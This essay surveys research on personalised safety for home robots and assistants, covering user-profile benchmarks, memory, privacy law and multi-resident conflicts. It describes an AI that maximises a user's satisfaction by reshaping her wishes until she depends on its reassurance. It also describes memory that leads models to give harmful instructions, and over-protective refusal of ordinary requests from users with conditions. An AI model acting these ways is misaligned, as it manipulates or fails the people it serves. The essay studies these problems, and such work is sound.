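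The researchers collected 157 user profiles, each a medical condition or a criminal record. Human annotators searched an existing safety dataset for requests that would be risky only from someone with a particular profile, and the researchers kept the ones GPT-4o agreed with. GPT-4o also wrote new requests, which people checked, and the researchers used a template to pair medical conditions with products that people with those conditions must avoid. These three methods produced 1,507 risky requests, which a model should refuse. Another 429 requests came from users with ordinary profiles, and a model should fulfil them.

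Eighteen models saw each request together with the profile.

| Model | Risky requests refused | Ordinary requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.4% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 91.8% |
| Average of all 18 | 18.6% | 81.6% |

The models refused 43.1% of risky questions but only 9.9% of risky tasks, such as placing an order. The low refusal rate for tasks is more worrying for a household robot, which mostly performs tasks. The subject matter may explain part of the gap, because many of the tasks came from the health template, and the models did worst on health.

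A low score doesn't always mean that a model behaved badly, because the test counts only refusals as safe. In one example, a person with depression wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita. Alcohol can make depression worse, but adults with depression are allowed to buy it, and many would find a refusal insulting. The test also can't detect a model that is too protective. The requests that a model should fulfil all come from people with ordinary profiles, so a model would get full marks if it refused every request from people with a medical condition or a criminal record and accepted every request from anyone else. A robot built to the same standard might refuse to hand a kettle to a blind resident.

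An earlier test, *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024), checked whether assistants use what a user has told them. A simulated user mentions a severe allergy, a phobia, a physical constraint or a trauma trigger, asks three trivia questions, and then asks whether to do something that would be dangerous or distressing for them in particular. Users with a phobia also say that they have "no interest in overcoming it", which keeps the clinical argument against relief out of the test.

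Ten models, none newer than 2024, gave a suitable answer 75.1% of the time on average, but only 43.2% when the user mentioned three companions who were keen on the activity. With two companions, the average was 47.8%. It rose to 94.6% when Alberts and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to consider the user's risks, sensitivities and constraints, but only to 51.5% with a general request to be helpful and harmless.

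So the models usually had the fact they needed and could use it, but often didn't. In and colleagues found something similar when they had each model list what to avoid for a particular user before answering. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate for the risky requests from 63.8% to 83.5%, although the average across 15 models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%. A robot that forgets about the ornament halfway through dusting may need a reminder more than further information about the resident.

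### How much context helps

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a test of how much safer a model's answers are when it has information about the user. Its 14,000 scenarios cover health, money, relationships and four other areas. Six models answered questions with and without a profile of up to ten facts about the user, such as age, emotional state and any history of self-harm. The average safety rating was 2.8 out of 5 without the profile and 4.0 with it.

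The benefit is probably smaller than the rating suggests. One third of the rating measures how well the answer fits the user's circumstances, so a model that doesn't know those circumstances will lose marks. People also rarely reveal so much. Half of the scenarios came from Reddit posts, and only 0.4% of the posts that Wu and colleagues examined contained at least seven of the ten facts.

Some facts about a person improved safety much more than others. A system called RAISE therefore asks for the most useful facts first and stops when it has enough to answer safely. It improved the models' safety ratings by up to 31.6% while asking an average of 2.7 questions. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a robot to know only a few relevant things about a person.

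*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for newer models. The study collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an AI judge rated the safety of the same advice with and without a profile of the person receiving it. For highly vulnerable people, the rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") out of 7 when the judge saw the profile. For people with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

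Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the user to each question. One version used the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, and another used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither version fully closed the gap. The researchers call the work exploratory and did not formally check the judge's ratings against human ones. Current models may also do better. Dusting depends on much less of a person's life than financial advice does, so a robot may need only one fact to leave an ornament alone.

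Profiles meant to protect people can quickly become very intimate. The profiles in *PENGUIN* include mental health, and those in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) add disability and substance use, because the risk depends on how such facts combine with the situation. *SafeCRS* (2026), a recommendation system, treats a user's trauma history as a possible reason not to suggest a horror film. In *PSG-Agent* (2025), one component extracts a profile from past chats instead of relying on the user to volunteer these facts for the purpose. Another uses the profile to give each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and decide whether to refuse.

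### When memory makes an assistant less safe

Knowing more about a user can also make an assistant less careful. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call intent legitimation, in which harmless facts about a user lead a model to assume that a harmful request has an innocent purpose. In their example, an assistant remembers that a user called Audrey goes hiking, so it mistakes a malicious request for a question about campfires and gives her detailed instructions.

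Their test, PS-Bench, uses ten fictional people with long chat histories about work, hobbies and plans. The researchers attached five memory systems to each of five language models and sent them harmful requests from existing safety tests, along with three retrieved memories. They compared the answers with those the same models gave without memory. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer.

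| Model | Without memory | With memory (range across five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Memory raised the rate of harmful answers in all 25 combinations, by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the same model without it. The largest figure is so high partly because DeepSeek rarely gave harmful answers without memory. In absolute terms, the increases ranged from about 4 to 22 percentage points, which is a lot for memories that contain nothing malicious.

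Guo and colleagues also added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness. Harmful answers increased mainly when the request was related to the theme, so the content of the memories mattered more than their number. When they rewrote the requests to suit each person's life, the effect was largest for Deborah, who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support. It was much smaller for Evan, who mostly chatted about his daily routine. Deborah and Evan are only two fictional people, but the comparison suggests that memory may be riskiest for the people who rely on an assistant most.

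Mem0, which stores more abstract memories than the other systems, had the lowest rate of harmful answers with four of the five models. A short reminder not to use personal information to justify unsafe requests reduced GPT-4o mini's harmful answers by between 19% and 32%, depending on the memory system. With the reminder, two of the systems remained about as good at answering questions about the user's past, but the third scored 19% lower.

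### From a chatbot to a robot

The findings of U-SafeBench and PS-Bench are compatible, because a model can fail to account for a fact that makes a request dangerous and still give too much weight to one that makes a request look innocent. A robot that plans with a similar model could make both mistakes. Suppose a resident who fears contamination asks it to mix bleach with a descaler, which can release poisonous gas. A robot with no memory of her might refuse, while one with a record of how often she scrubs the bathroom might treat the request as ordinary cleaning.

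But these tests don't measure how often a robot would hurt anyone. AI judges scored nearly all of the answers, and no real user acted on them. Guo and colleagues did not test a robot arm, or even assistants that could use tools. A chatbot's advice usually does harm only if the user follows it, whereas a robot can move the ornament before the resident knows about it.

A robot that refuses to bring someone their medicine may harm them, whereas U-SafeBench and PS-Bench count a chatbot as safe when it refuses a risky request.

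The tests also gave the models facts that a robot would often have to infer. A reference book can list the medicines to avoid during pregnancy, but not the ornaments that a particular person can't bear to see moved. So although the chatbot results are good evidence that a machine can misuse facts it already has, they are little help in deciding whether it should collect more.

### From a habit to a diagnosis

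A robot overreaches when it infers, stores or acts on more about a person than the evidence supports or the person has agreed to, for example by recording a diagnosis because her shelf is tidy. In the earlier calculation, a robot that saw a resident put her ornament back three times became 96% sure that she was sensitive to its position. If we treat that sensitivity as an ordering symptom, the estimated chance that she has ever had OCD is about 40%, because only 41.3% of people with ordering symptoms in the World Mental Health surveys had ever had it. Seeing her put the ornament back again won't raise the chance above 41.3% unless people with OCD do this more often than others with the same symptom.

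A robot that wrote "OCD" in her file would therefore be mistaken more often than not. The label would also add little, since the robot should leave the ornament alone whether or not she has OCD. Even a correct diagnosis could wrong her if she had never sought one and didn't want one from a machine.

If a robot wrongly infers that a person has OCD and stores that label, the label may influence how it interprets everything the person does for years. It might then treat an ordinary request to straighten a picture as a symptom. Without the stored label, the robot could revise its inference the next day.

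Disclosure can hurt her even if the label is correct. Her son might use a log of her checking to argue that she can't live alone. A seller could learn that she is likely to pay for reassurance. In and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their dataset to train a model that gives people harmful answers tailored to their conditions. A household record of what upsets her carries a similar risk, because someone could use it to upset her deliberately.

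### A routine learned without permission

People may object to a robot acting on what it has learned about them, even when the action is meant to help. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, had 162 people online each read one of six stories about a robot that could not carry out a request and did something else instead. In one, the user asks the robot to clean the kitchen table, but someone else has told it not to touch the table. The robot knows that the user normally cleans the counter before dinner, so it cleans the counter.

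Of the people who read the story in which the robot took this kind of initiative, 37% thought its action was inappropriate. Some found it unsettling that the robot knew the user's routine. One of them asked, "How did it even get to know my routine?"

In another of the study's stories, the user asks for a drink without saying which, and the robot chooses one using the user's past habits and known preferences. Only 18% thought this was inappropriate, so the study doesn't show that people dislike robots learning their habits in general. People may have objected less because the user had asked for a drink but hadn't asked the robot to clean the counter. But different people read each story, and the stories differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the objection to the cleaning was about privacy.

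Lee and colleagues then had 24 people interact with a real robot in similar stories. In eight people's stories, the robot read text messages and listened to conversations without permission. Four of the eight considered the privacy risk severe. Most were willing to give up some privacy for a more useful robot, as long as they knew what it was doing and stayed in control. Four wanted to set limits on what it could access and where it could go, and to change those limits later.

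This supports asking permission more than it supports a ban on learning. But we can't infer from eight people discussing an imagined intrusion how residents would feel after living with such a robot for a year. People who volunteer to meet a robot may also be more relaxed about robots than most. A resident who can't cook or dress without the robot has less real control than these participants had in mind, because refusing permission could mean losing its help.

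### Making a person easier to satisfy

A robot with a detailed model of a person could also change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies machines that affect the wishes they are supposed to satisfy. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and it learns that easing her health worries earns more reward than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up satisfied but eating badly, which might have horrified her earlier self.

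In simplified form, a machine that maximises a person's satisfaction day by day tries to make this sum as large as possible:

U = Σ R(θₜ, aₜ)

Here, aₜ is what the machine does on day t, θₜ is the person's state of mind that day, including their wishes, and R is how they rate the action in that state. The sum covers all the days the machine plans for. Because the machine's actions can change θ, it can sometimes increase the total by giving the person wishes that are easier to satisfy.

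Suppose a resident rates a day of the robot's silence about her shelf at 0 and a first day of unrequested reassurance at −3. She then starts to depend on the reassurance and rates each further day of it at +1. Over H days, constant reassurance scores −3 + (H − 1), or H − 4. A robot that plans one day ahead stays silent, but one that plans five or more days ahead starts reassuring her. Her dependence raises the robot's score, so it can make her ill without intending to.

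A designer could rate every day by her original wishes, θ₀. Reassurance then scores −3 each day, so the robot never starts. But if she was already dependent when the robot arrived, her dependent wishes become the standard. The robot would keep reassuring her even after she decided she wanted to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

They compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing wishes should count, and find problems with all of them. Some give the machine a reason to influence people in undesirable ways, and others make it too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule prevents the robot from making the resident dependent, since her original self objects. But it could also block a plan she had agreed with her clinician, if the self who is distressed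 by the crooked ornament counts as a version of her.

The argument shows that a machine could have an incentive to change people, but not how often a real robot would discover and use such a strategy. A maker can reduce the incentive by judging the robot on whether it followed the resident's instructions instead of how pleased she seems each day. But the maker would still need to check whether the robot was influencing her instructions.

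### What European law forbids

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The rule covers mental as well as physical health, and a company can't avoid it by leaving out the diagnosis. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection for sensitive data extends to facts that someone could deduce from other information. In that case, someone could deduce an official's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying them for someone else.

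In a 2023 case about Meta, the court said that the ban applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct. A maker that infers OCD from a resident's shelf would therefore probably be processing health data even if she had never had the disorder. A bare list of ornaments that the robot must not touch is less clearly health data, because people might make one for many reasons. A log of her straightening the same ornament forty times a day would be more likely to count.

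The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so a resident who keeps notes about herself on her own robot has no duties under it. A manufacturer or care company that receives those notes usually has them.

A separate law, the EU's AI Act, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, such harm can build up over time. A robot that deepened a resident's severe OCD to sell her a reassurance service might well be illegal. The ban would probably not cover a robot that made her slightly more dependent without serious harm, or one that merely stored too much information about her.

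The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A private home is usually neither, although it is a workplace for a paid carer. Elsewhere, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, so makers will face stricter duties once those rules apply. Its definition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. It would therefore cover a robot that inferred distress from the resident's face, but not one that inferred the same distress from seeing that she had put the ornament back.

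### Safeguards and what they cost

Since the law leaves so much open, a designer has to decide what the robot needs to know. A reasonable test for each fact is whether it would change what the robot does. A diagnosis usually fails this test if the resident has already said what to leave alone. The robot can store "do not move this" without storing the reason.

Leaving out the reason makes the robot less accurate in two situations. After an accident, it won't know whether the resident would want to hear about it. She can solve that without naming a medical condition by adding "if it moves, tell me where it is" or "put it back and don't mention it". The robot also won't know how to treat a new object. If it knew that she found things by touch, it could work out that a new lamp needed a fixed place too. Without the reason, it has to ask or leave the lamp alone. One protected ornament is probably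 enough reason to be careful with the objects near it, so the drawback is mostly that some things get dusted less often.

**Keeping the data in the home** makes it harder for the maker to sell them or lose them in a breach, but the robot might then have to rely on a smaller model. In APOLLO's results, the small model was worse at putting objects away when it had no large language model to consult, but better at recognising which ones to leave alone. For a resident who mainly wants the robot not to touch her things, the small model alone might be an improvement.

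Local storage has a less obvious drawback for other people, because systems that predict one person's habits often learn from many others. People with severe sensitivities are already rare in the data these systems learn from, and if their data never leave their homes, future robots will go on learning mostly from everyone else. Instead of collecting data from every customer, makers could pay volunteers who are blind or autistic or who have OCD to take part in separate studies. Local storage also doesn't stop a relative from reading the data, so the resident may need a password that the rest of the household doesn't know.

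**Letting the resident inspect and delete entries** would have helped the EgoAsk participant who complained that the robot said it had remembered something without saying what. This works best when the entries are written rules. Kapelyukh and Johns's network stored a person's taste as a few numbers, and a resident couldn't find a mistake by looking at them. Written rules may predict less precisely where she would put a new cup, but she can read and correct them.

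If the resident deletes the entry to protect her privacy and the robot then treats her as a stranger, it could move her ornament and ruin another afternoon. In the dusting calculation, moving a stranger's ornament was better on average than leaving the shelf alone. After a deletion, the robot should therefore leave the object alone until she says otherwise. A list of every time she checked the shelf could also give someone with OCD something new to check, so the screen should show her current instructions instead.

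**Expiry dates** limit how long old information can mislead the robot or leak. They suit raw evidence, such as video or a record of when a person straightened a shelf, because the robot no longer needs it once the person has confirmed an instruction. After the evidence is deleted, though, the robot can't use it to check an inference. An instruction should not expire without the person being told, or the robot might move an ornament they had asked it to leave alone.

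The robot could instead ask her once a year whether the instruction still applies. Suppose the question does her 4 units of harm if she still minds and almost none if she doesn't, and that a clean shelf is worth 1 unit a week to her. If q is the chance that she has stopped minding, asking has an expected benefit of about 52q over the next year and an expected harm of about 4(1 − q), so it is worthwhile when q is above about 7%. If her sensitivity is unlikely to change, the robot should keep following the instruction and let her raise the subject.

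The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, so a person who agreed by pressing one button shouldn't have to write to the manufacturer to change her mind. If she withdraws consent, the robot loses what it learned with her permission, and its predictions get worse. If the manufacturer has used her data to train a model for other customers, deleting her file won't remove the data's influence on that model. The manufacturer may have to retrain the model without her data, so it would do better to keep her data out of shared models unless she separately agrees.

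Her consent also means little if the robot stops working when she withdraws it. It should still be able to vacuum the floor, wipe empty surfaces and fetch what she asks for, none of which requires a profile of her. She would have to dust the shelf herself or put up with the dust, which is a minor inconvenience unless she can't reach it.

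## When people in one home are harmed by different things

A resident who lives alone can tell her robot to leave a shelf dusty without harming anyone else. If she shares the house, an instruction that protects her may harm the people she lives with.

Suppose four people share a living room. One of them is blind and finds her way using an armchair that stands between the stairs and the kitchen. The other three have to walk around it carrying plates and laundry, so they ask the robot to push it against the wall. Moving the chair would do 9 units of harm to the blind resident, and leaving it would do 4 units to each of the others.

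| Option | Loss to the blind resident | Loss to each of the other three | Total loss | Worst loss to one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the chair | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Leave the chair | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

A robot that minimises the total loss moves the chair, because 9 is less than 12. A robot that minimises the worst loss to any one person leaves it, because 4 is less than 9. If Lᵢ(a) is the loss that action *a* causes person *i*, the total-loss rule minimises Σᵢ Lᵢ(a) and the worst-loss rule minimises maxᵢ Lᵢ(a).

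All four residents may be honest and right about their own interests. If so, the robot can accurately measure harm by each person's interests and still not know what to do with the chair.

Each rule leads to odd results when the number of people changes. If the robot compares total losses and one of the three moves out, the loss from leaving the chair falls to 8, so the robot leaves it there. When a new lodger arrives, the robot moves the chair, although nothing about the blind resident has changed. Under the worst-loss rule, the chair would stay even in a care home where thirty people had to walk around it. Tait rules out justifying severe damage to one person by adding up benefits to many, but this would protect the blind resident only if a loss of 9 counted as severe.

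### Comparing one person's loss with another's

The total-loss rule assumes that one unit is the same size for everybody, and its answer depends heavily on this assumption. If the blind resident's units were a third larger than the others', her loss would be 12 and the two options would tie. The worst-loss rule depends only on whose loss is greatest. Under that rule, the robot would move the chair only if her loss were less than half the stated figure, so a measurement error is less likely to change the answer.

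In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves several people with different wishes. They describe a utilitarian criterion, which adds up everyone's rewards, and an egalitarian one, which counts only the lowest. The person with the lowest reward isn't always the one who loses the most. If one of the three housemates is in constant pain and much worse off than the others, a robot using the egalitarian criterion would move the chair for him, even though he loses only 4 if it stays.

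A robot can't tell from behaviour alone how strong a preference is, so watching people doesn't give it a common unit for comparing residents' preferences. An earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), handles this by assuming that every person's utilities add up to the same total, as if each resident had 100 points to divide among everything they cared about in the house.

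Giving everyone the same total number of points stops one person from dominating every decision, but it can badly understate the losses of someone with many sensitivities. Suppose each person has 100 points, and the blind resident relies equally on the positions of twenty objects, including the chair. She can give the chair only 5 points, while a housemate who is mildly annoyed by it and doesn't care about anything else can give it all 100.

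### Why exaggeration pays

Under the total-loss rule, the blind resident can keep the chair where it is by reporting a loss of 13. Under the worst-loss rule, any of the other three can have it moved by reporting a loss of 10. The honest residents then have a reason to exaggerate too. Limiting each report to 10 doesn't solve the problem, because everyone may report 10. The totals are then 10 and 30, so the total-loss rule becomes a majority vote, and the worst-loss rule produces a tie.

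People can also exaggerate through their actions. In the later of the two papers, Fickinger and colleagues show that someone can influence a robot that learns from behaviour by acting as though they like or dislike a thing more than they do. A housemate might exaggerate how hard it is to squeeze past the chair whenever the robot is watching.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved, roughly, that a method of group decision can rule out any advantage from lying about one's wishes only if it limits the choice to two outcomes, lets one person decide, or picks at random between methods of those kinds. The residents have two options for the chair, so they could take a simple vote and nobody would gain by lying. But the blind resident would lose three to one, even if moving the chair cost her 90. If somebody suggested a third place for the chair, the guarantee of honest voting would no longer hold.

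In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in systems that learn from people's ratings. They proved that people can gain by misreporting both under methods based on total welfare and under methods based on the welfare of the worst-off person. With a total-welfare method, one dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But any method that fully removes the incentive to lie may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare for k people, or a quarter in a home of four.

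One partial remedy uses a median, which limits how far one extreme report can move the result. Under certain assumptions, the incentive to lie shrinks as people provide more data. But a simple median would not help the blind resident. She loses 9 if the chair is moved and the other three residents each gain 4, so the median gain is 4 and the robot moves it. The median would still be 4 if she lost 90. A method that resists exaggeration by ignoring the size of extreme claims will also ignore a real and severe sensitivity.

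Fickinger, Critch and colleagues suggest another remedy for false claims, which is to learn from tasks whose results matter to the person doing them. Someone who pretends then gets a worse result. In an example with three voters and three options, this reduced the share of preferences that made lying worthwhile from one third to one ninth. At home, the robot could ask whoever wanted the chair moved to push it aside themselves for a week. That would be unfair to a resident with a bad back, who might give up even if the chair bothered him most.

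Economists have also designed payment schemes in which each person pays for the loss that their answer causes others. If the blind resident kept the chair in place by reporting 13, she would owe the other three 12 units' worth of money. That is more than the 9 she would save, so she would have no reason to exaggerate. But if her loss really were 13, she would still have to pay the 12 to keep finding her way to her own kitchen.

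These results show what people could gain by lying, but not how often housemates would do it. Some residents may understate their losses to avoid a quarrel, which would mislead the robot just as much.

### What robot models favour

A robot that plans with an AI model may also tend to favour some considerations over others. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested this with 8,707 household images. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying, and the robot could mop the floor or comfort her.

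1. They took details of real people from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries, and had language models write a household scene for each person.
2. The models proposed 17 things the robot could do next, each meant to serve a different value.
3. The models wrote how each person affected would react to every action. They used these reactions to label the value the action served.
4. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's point of view.
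5. Automatic checks and a manual review reduced 16,000 scenes to 8,707, with about seven actions each.

Han and colleagues tested ten models that robotics researchers use, including versions of Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2, Molmo2 and InternVL3. When asked for the most appropriate action, the models tended to favour safety and accommodation over privacy and protecting sensitive information. Accommodation here means fitting in with people's behaviour and is unrelated to OCD.

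The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their usual choice, but 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted. Six of the ten models did worse than random picking, which would have scored about 20%. Models often failed to choose an action even when they had correctly identified which value it served.

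A household might agree that privacy matters most, tell its robot so, and find its behavior unchanged. Training can help a lot. Han and colleagues raised one small model's score on the conflicting cases from 18% to 78% by training it on similar examples. They did not include closed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which may follow such instructions better.

*Robot Values* is less useful for conflicts like the one over the chair. Only 37% of the images show more than one person, and no real household judged the results. The instructions for writing scenes also barred "invisible preferences" as the only reason for a difficult choice. A scene with a crying woman meets that requirement, but one with a resident who can't bear to have an ornament moved might not, because that resident might look like anyone else.

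*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, in simulated homes where residents talked and reacted to the robot. All the frontier models did worst on the 100 episodes involving several people, especially when residents made competing requests. Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome. The conflict over the chair has no agreed answer, so a robot may do even worse with it.

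### Should the robot obey its owner?

A robot could settle conflicts by obeying its owner. In February 2015, the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked the public about this idea. Some people in an earlier poll had said that a self-driving car should protect its passengers because they had bought it. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) asked the robotics news site's readers whether the same idea applied to care robots.

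The poll described two patients. Emma is 68, an alcoholic, and too unwell to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her an alcoholic drink. The poll asked, "should the care robot fetch the drink for her?" It then asked whether the answer would change if she owned the robot. Jack is 42, severely obese, and has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. His doctor has advised a healthy diet, and he tells the robot to bring him junk food.

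Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll with 325 responses. In both of the poll's cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but less than half thought so if someone else did. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey said it should never obey if somebody else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

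Respondents chose to take part, and many probably came from a robotics website, so these figures don't measure public opinion. Each respondent also considered both versions of each case, which drew attention to ownership. The contradiction in their answers is more informative than the percentages, because it suggests that some people rely on ownership when judging a case, although they wouldn't defend it as a principle.

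For *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach people on their wellbeing. When participants talked about owning the robot, they often meant owning its data. Participants in a group of four academics said they wouldn't use such a robot if their employer could see the data. They feared surveillance and pressure to "perform a type of wellness" at work. They seemed more willing to trust a healthcare provider.

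The workshops were small, and people confide more in a coaching robot than in one that dusts. Still, the participants' worry about employers applies to relatives too. Suppose the son of the resident with OCD buys the robot for her. If owning it let him read the record of her checking and overrule her instructions, he would have a good deal of control over her daily life.

Suppose he moves in with her and tells the robot to stop putting her ornament back, but she wants it to continue. He may be right that its help is bad for her, although the research on accommodation leaves cause and effect uncertain. They need a better way to settle the disagreement than deferring to whoever bought the robot.

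### Whose room and whose things

A robot could give priority to the person whose room it is in or whose belongings it is handling. This works well for the ornament, which belongs to the resident and stands on her shelf, so the robot puts it back when she asks. Her son can decide how the robot treats his own room. Nobody can change the outcome by exaggerating their harm, and the robot doesn't have to compare anyone's losses.

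The chair stands in a shared room, so the robot would have to go by who owns it. If it belongs to one of the three housemates, he can have it moved, even though the blind resident loses more than twice as much as he gains. If she had brought it with her, it would stay. Who owns the chair has little to do with how moving it or leaving it would affect people, and a resident with few possessions would lose many of these disputes.

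Some harms also spread beyond the room where they start. If the resident has the robot check her shelf aloud all night, the noise may keep her son awake in the next room. He could then reasonably insist on quiet at night, but that wouldn't give him a say over where her ornament stands.

### The more urgent claim

Giving priority to the most urgent claim, in Scanlon's sense of urgency, would favor the blind resident. Her need to find her way around is more urgent than a shorter walk with the laundry, so the robot would leave the chair where it is. If one of the other three used a walking frame and couldn't get past the chair, his claim would be equally urgent, and the robot would need some other way to decide.

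Reasons are also easier to check than numbers, because the robot can see whether a walking frame fits through the gap but not whether a loss is 9 or 13.

Urgency is much less useful for settling the dispute between mother and son. Her distress today and the harm to her health next year may both be urgent, but both are harms to her. If the robot added her son's worry about her health to the harm to her health, it would count much of the same harm twice. His lost sleep is a separate harm, but his opinion about what would be good for her is advice, which she may take or refuse.

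Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, offer a way to weigh such reasons openly. They apply it to a robot that has to reconcile the wishes of a caregiver and a care recipient during a test of physical frailty. Each reason has a starting score from 0 to 1, and reasons can support or attack each other. For any claim with starting score τ, let E be the total strength of its supporting reasons minus the total strength of its attackers. The claim's final strength is

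τ + (1 − τ)E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive, and τ − τE²/(1 + E²) otherwise.

Suppose "put the ornament back" starts with a strength of 0.5, and the robot does it if the final strength is above 0.5. The mother's request supports it with a strength of 0.8. Her son's reason, that the help feeds her compulsion, attacks it with a strength of 0.9. E is therefore 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, which gives a final strength of 0.495, so the robot leaves the ornament crooked.

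Now she adds that she hasn't agreed to any treatment, which attacks her son's reason with a strength of 0.8. His reason falls to about 0.55, the claim rises to about 0.53, and the robot puts the ornament back. It would still put it back if he raised his starting score to the maximum of 1. But he could win by adding another strong reason that nobody answers, so people may exaggerate by adding more arguments.

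The residents can see which reasons decided the matter, an advantage over a model that gives no explanation. Someone still has to choose the starting scores, and Civit and colleagues' analysis shows that changing them can change the decision. A designer who believes that an adult's refusal of treatment should be final would do better to make it a fixed rule than to score it 0.8.

### House rules agreed in advance

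The residents could agree on rules before a dispute arises. One rule might be that nobody moves furniture in a shared room without the consent of anyone who relies on its position. The blind resident could then keep the chair where it is, and the others would have a reason to offer her something in return for her consent to move it. People are also less likely to exaggerate when they don't yet know which disputes a rule will decide.

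However, a majority can write unfair rules. If four residents vote on everything, three of them may repeatedly outvote the fourth, on the chair, the rug and the shelf. The fourth needs some protections that a vote can't remove, such as a safe route through the house. People who move in later should be able to ask for the rules to be reconsidered, and a resident with dementia may need someone to speak for them.

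A good rule for the mother and son would be that the robot changes how it responds to a person's symptoms only if that person agrees. The son could still ask the robot not to talk at night, and he could suggest that his mother write a plan with a clinician. If she agreed to a plan, the robot would follow it even if he thought it was too gentle.

Writing a rule is easier than getting a robot to follow it. *LUDIUS* includes a simulated week with a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year, in which the robot must follow given norms. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to do worse when they had to fulfil a request within household rules or safety constraints. A robot's maker could put the most important rules in ordinary software that blocks forbidden actions, so that enforcing them doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

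### Handing the decision back

The robot could also tell the residents that their instructions conflict and let them resolve the conflict themselves. They might think of an option that wasn't on the robot's list. For example, one of the three might offer to fit a handrail between the stairs and the kitchen. If moving the chair then meant a loss of only 2 for the blind resident and none for the others, the new plan would be the best option under both the total-loss rule and the worst-loss rule.

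The robot has to leave the chair somewhere while the residents talk. If the chair stays where it is, the three others are worse off each day the talks continue, and the blind resident has little reason to hurry. If the robot moves it first, she is the one worse off, and the others can stall. Leaving it in place seems better for a short time, because she could walk into something or lose her way if it were moved. The robot could set a deadline, after which a house rule would apply if the residents hadn't agreed.

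Handing the decision back is riskier for the mother because, if she depends on her son for shopping and company, he can get his way without persuading her. The robot should keep helping her as she asked while they discuss it, and it shouldn't treat her silence in front of him as consent. If he threatens to stop caring for her, she needs someone else to turn to.

Even a simple household task can draw a robot into family arguments. For *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers placed a robot with each of ten families for four days to remind them about routines they had chosen. Families welcomed the reminders, and parents especially liked having less reminding to do, but in interviews families also described tensions over timing, authority and family dynamics. A robot that passes on a parent's instruction gets involved in who may tell whom what to do in the family, and so would a robot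 that refused to put a mother's ornament back because her son told it not to.
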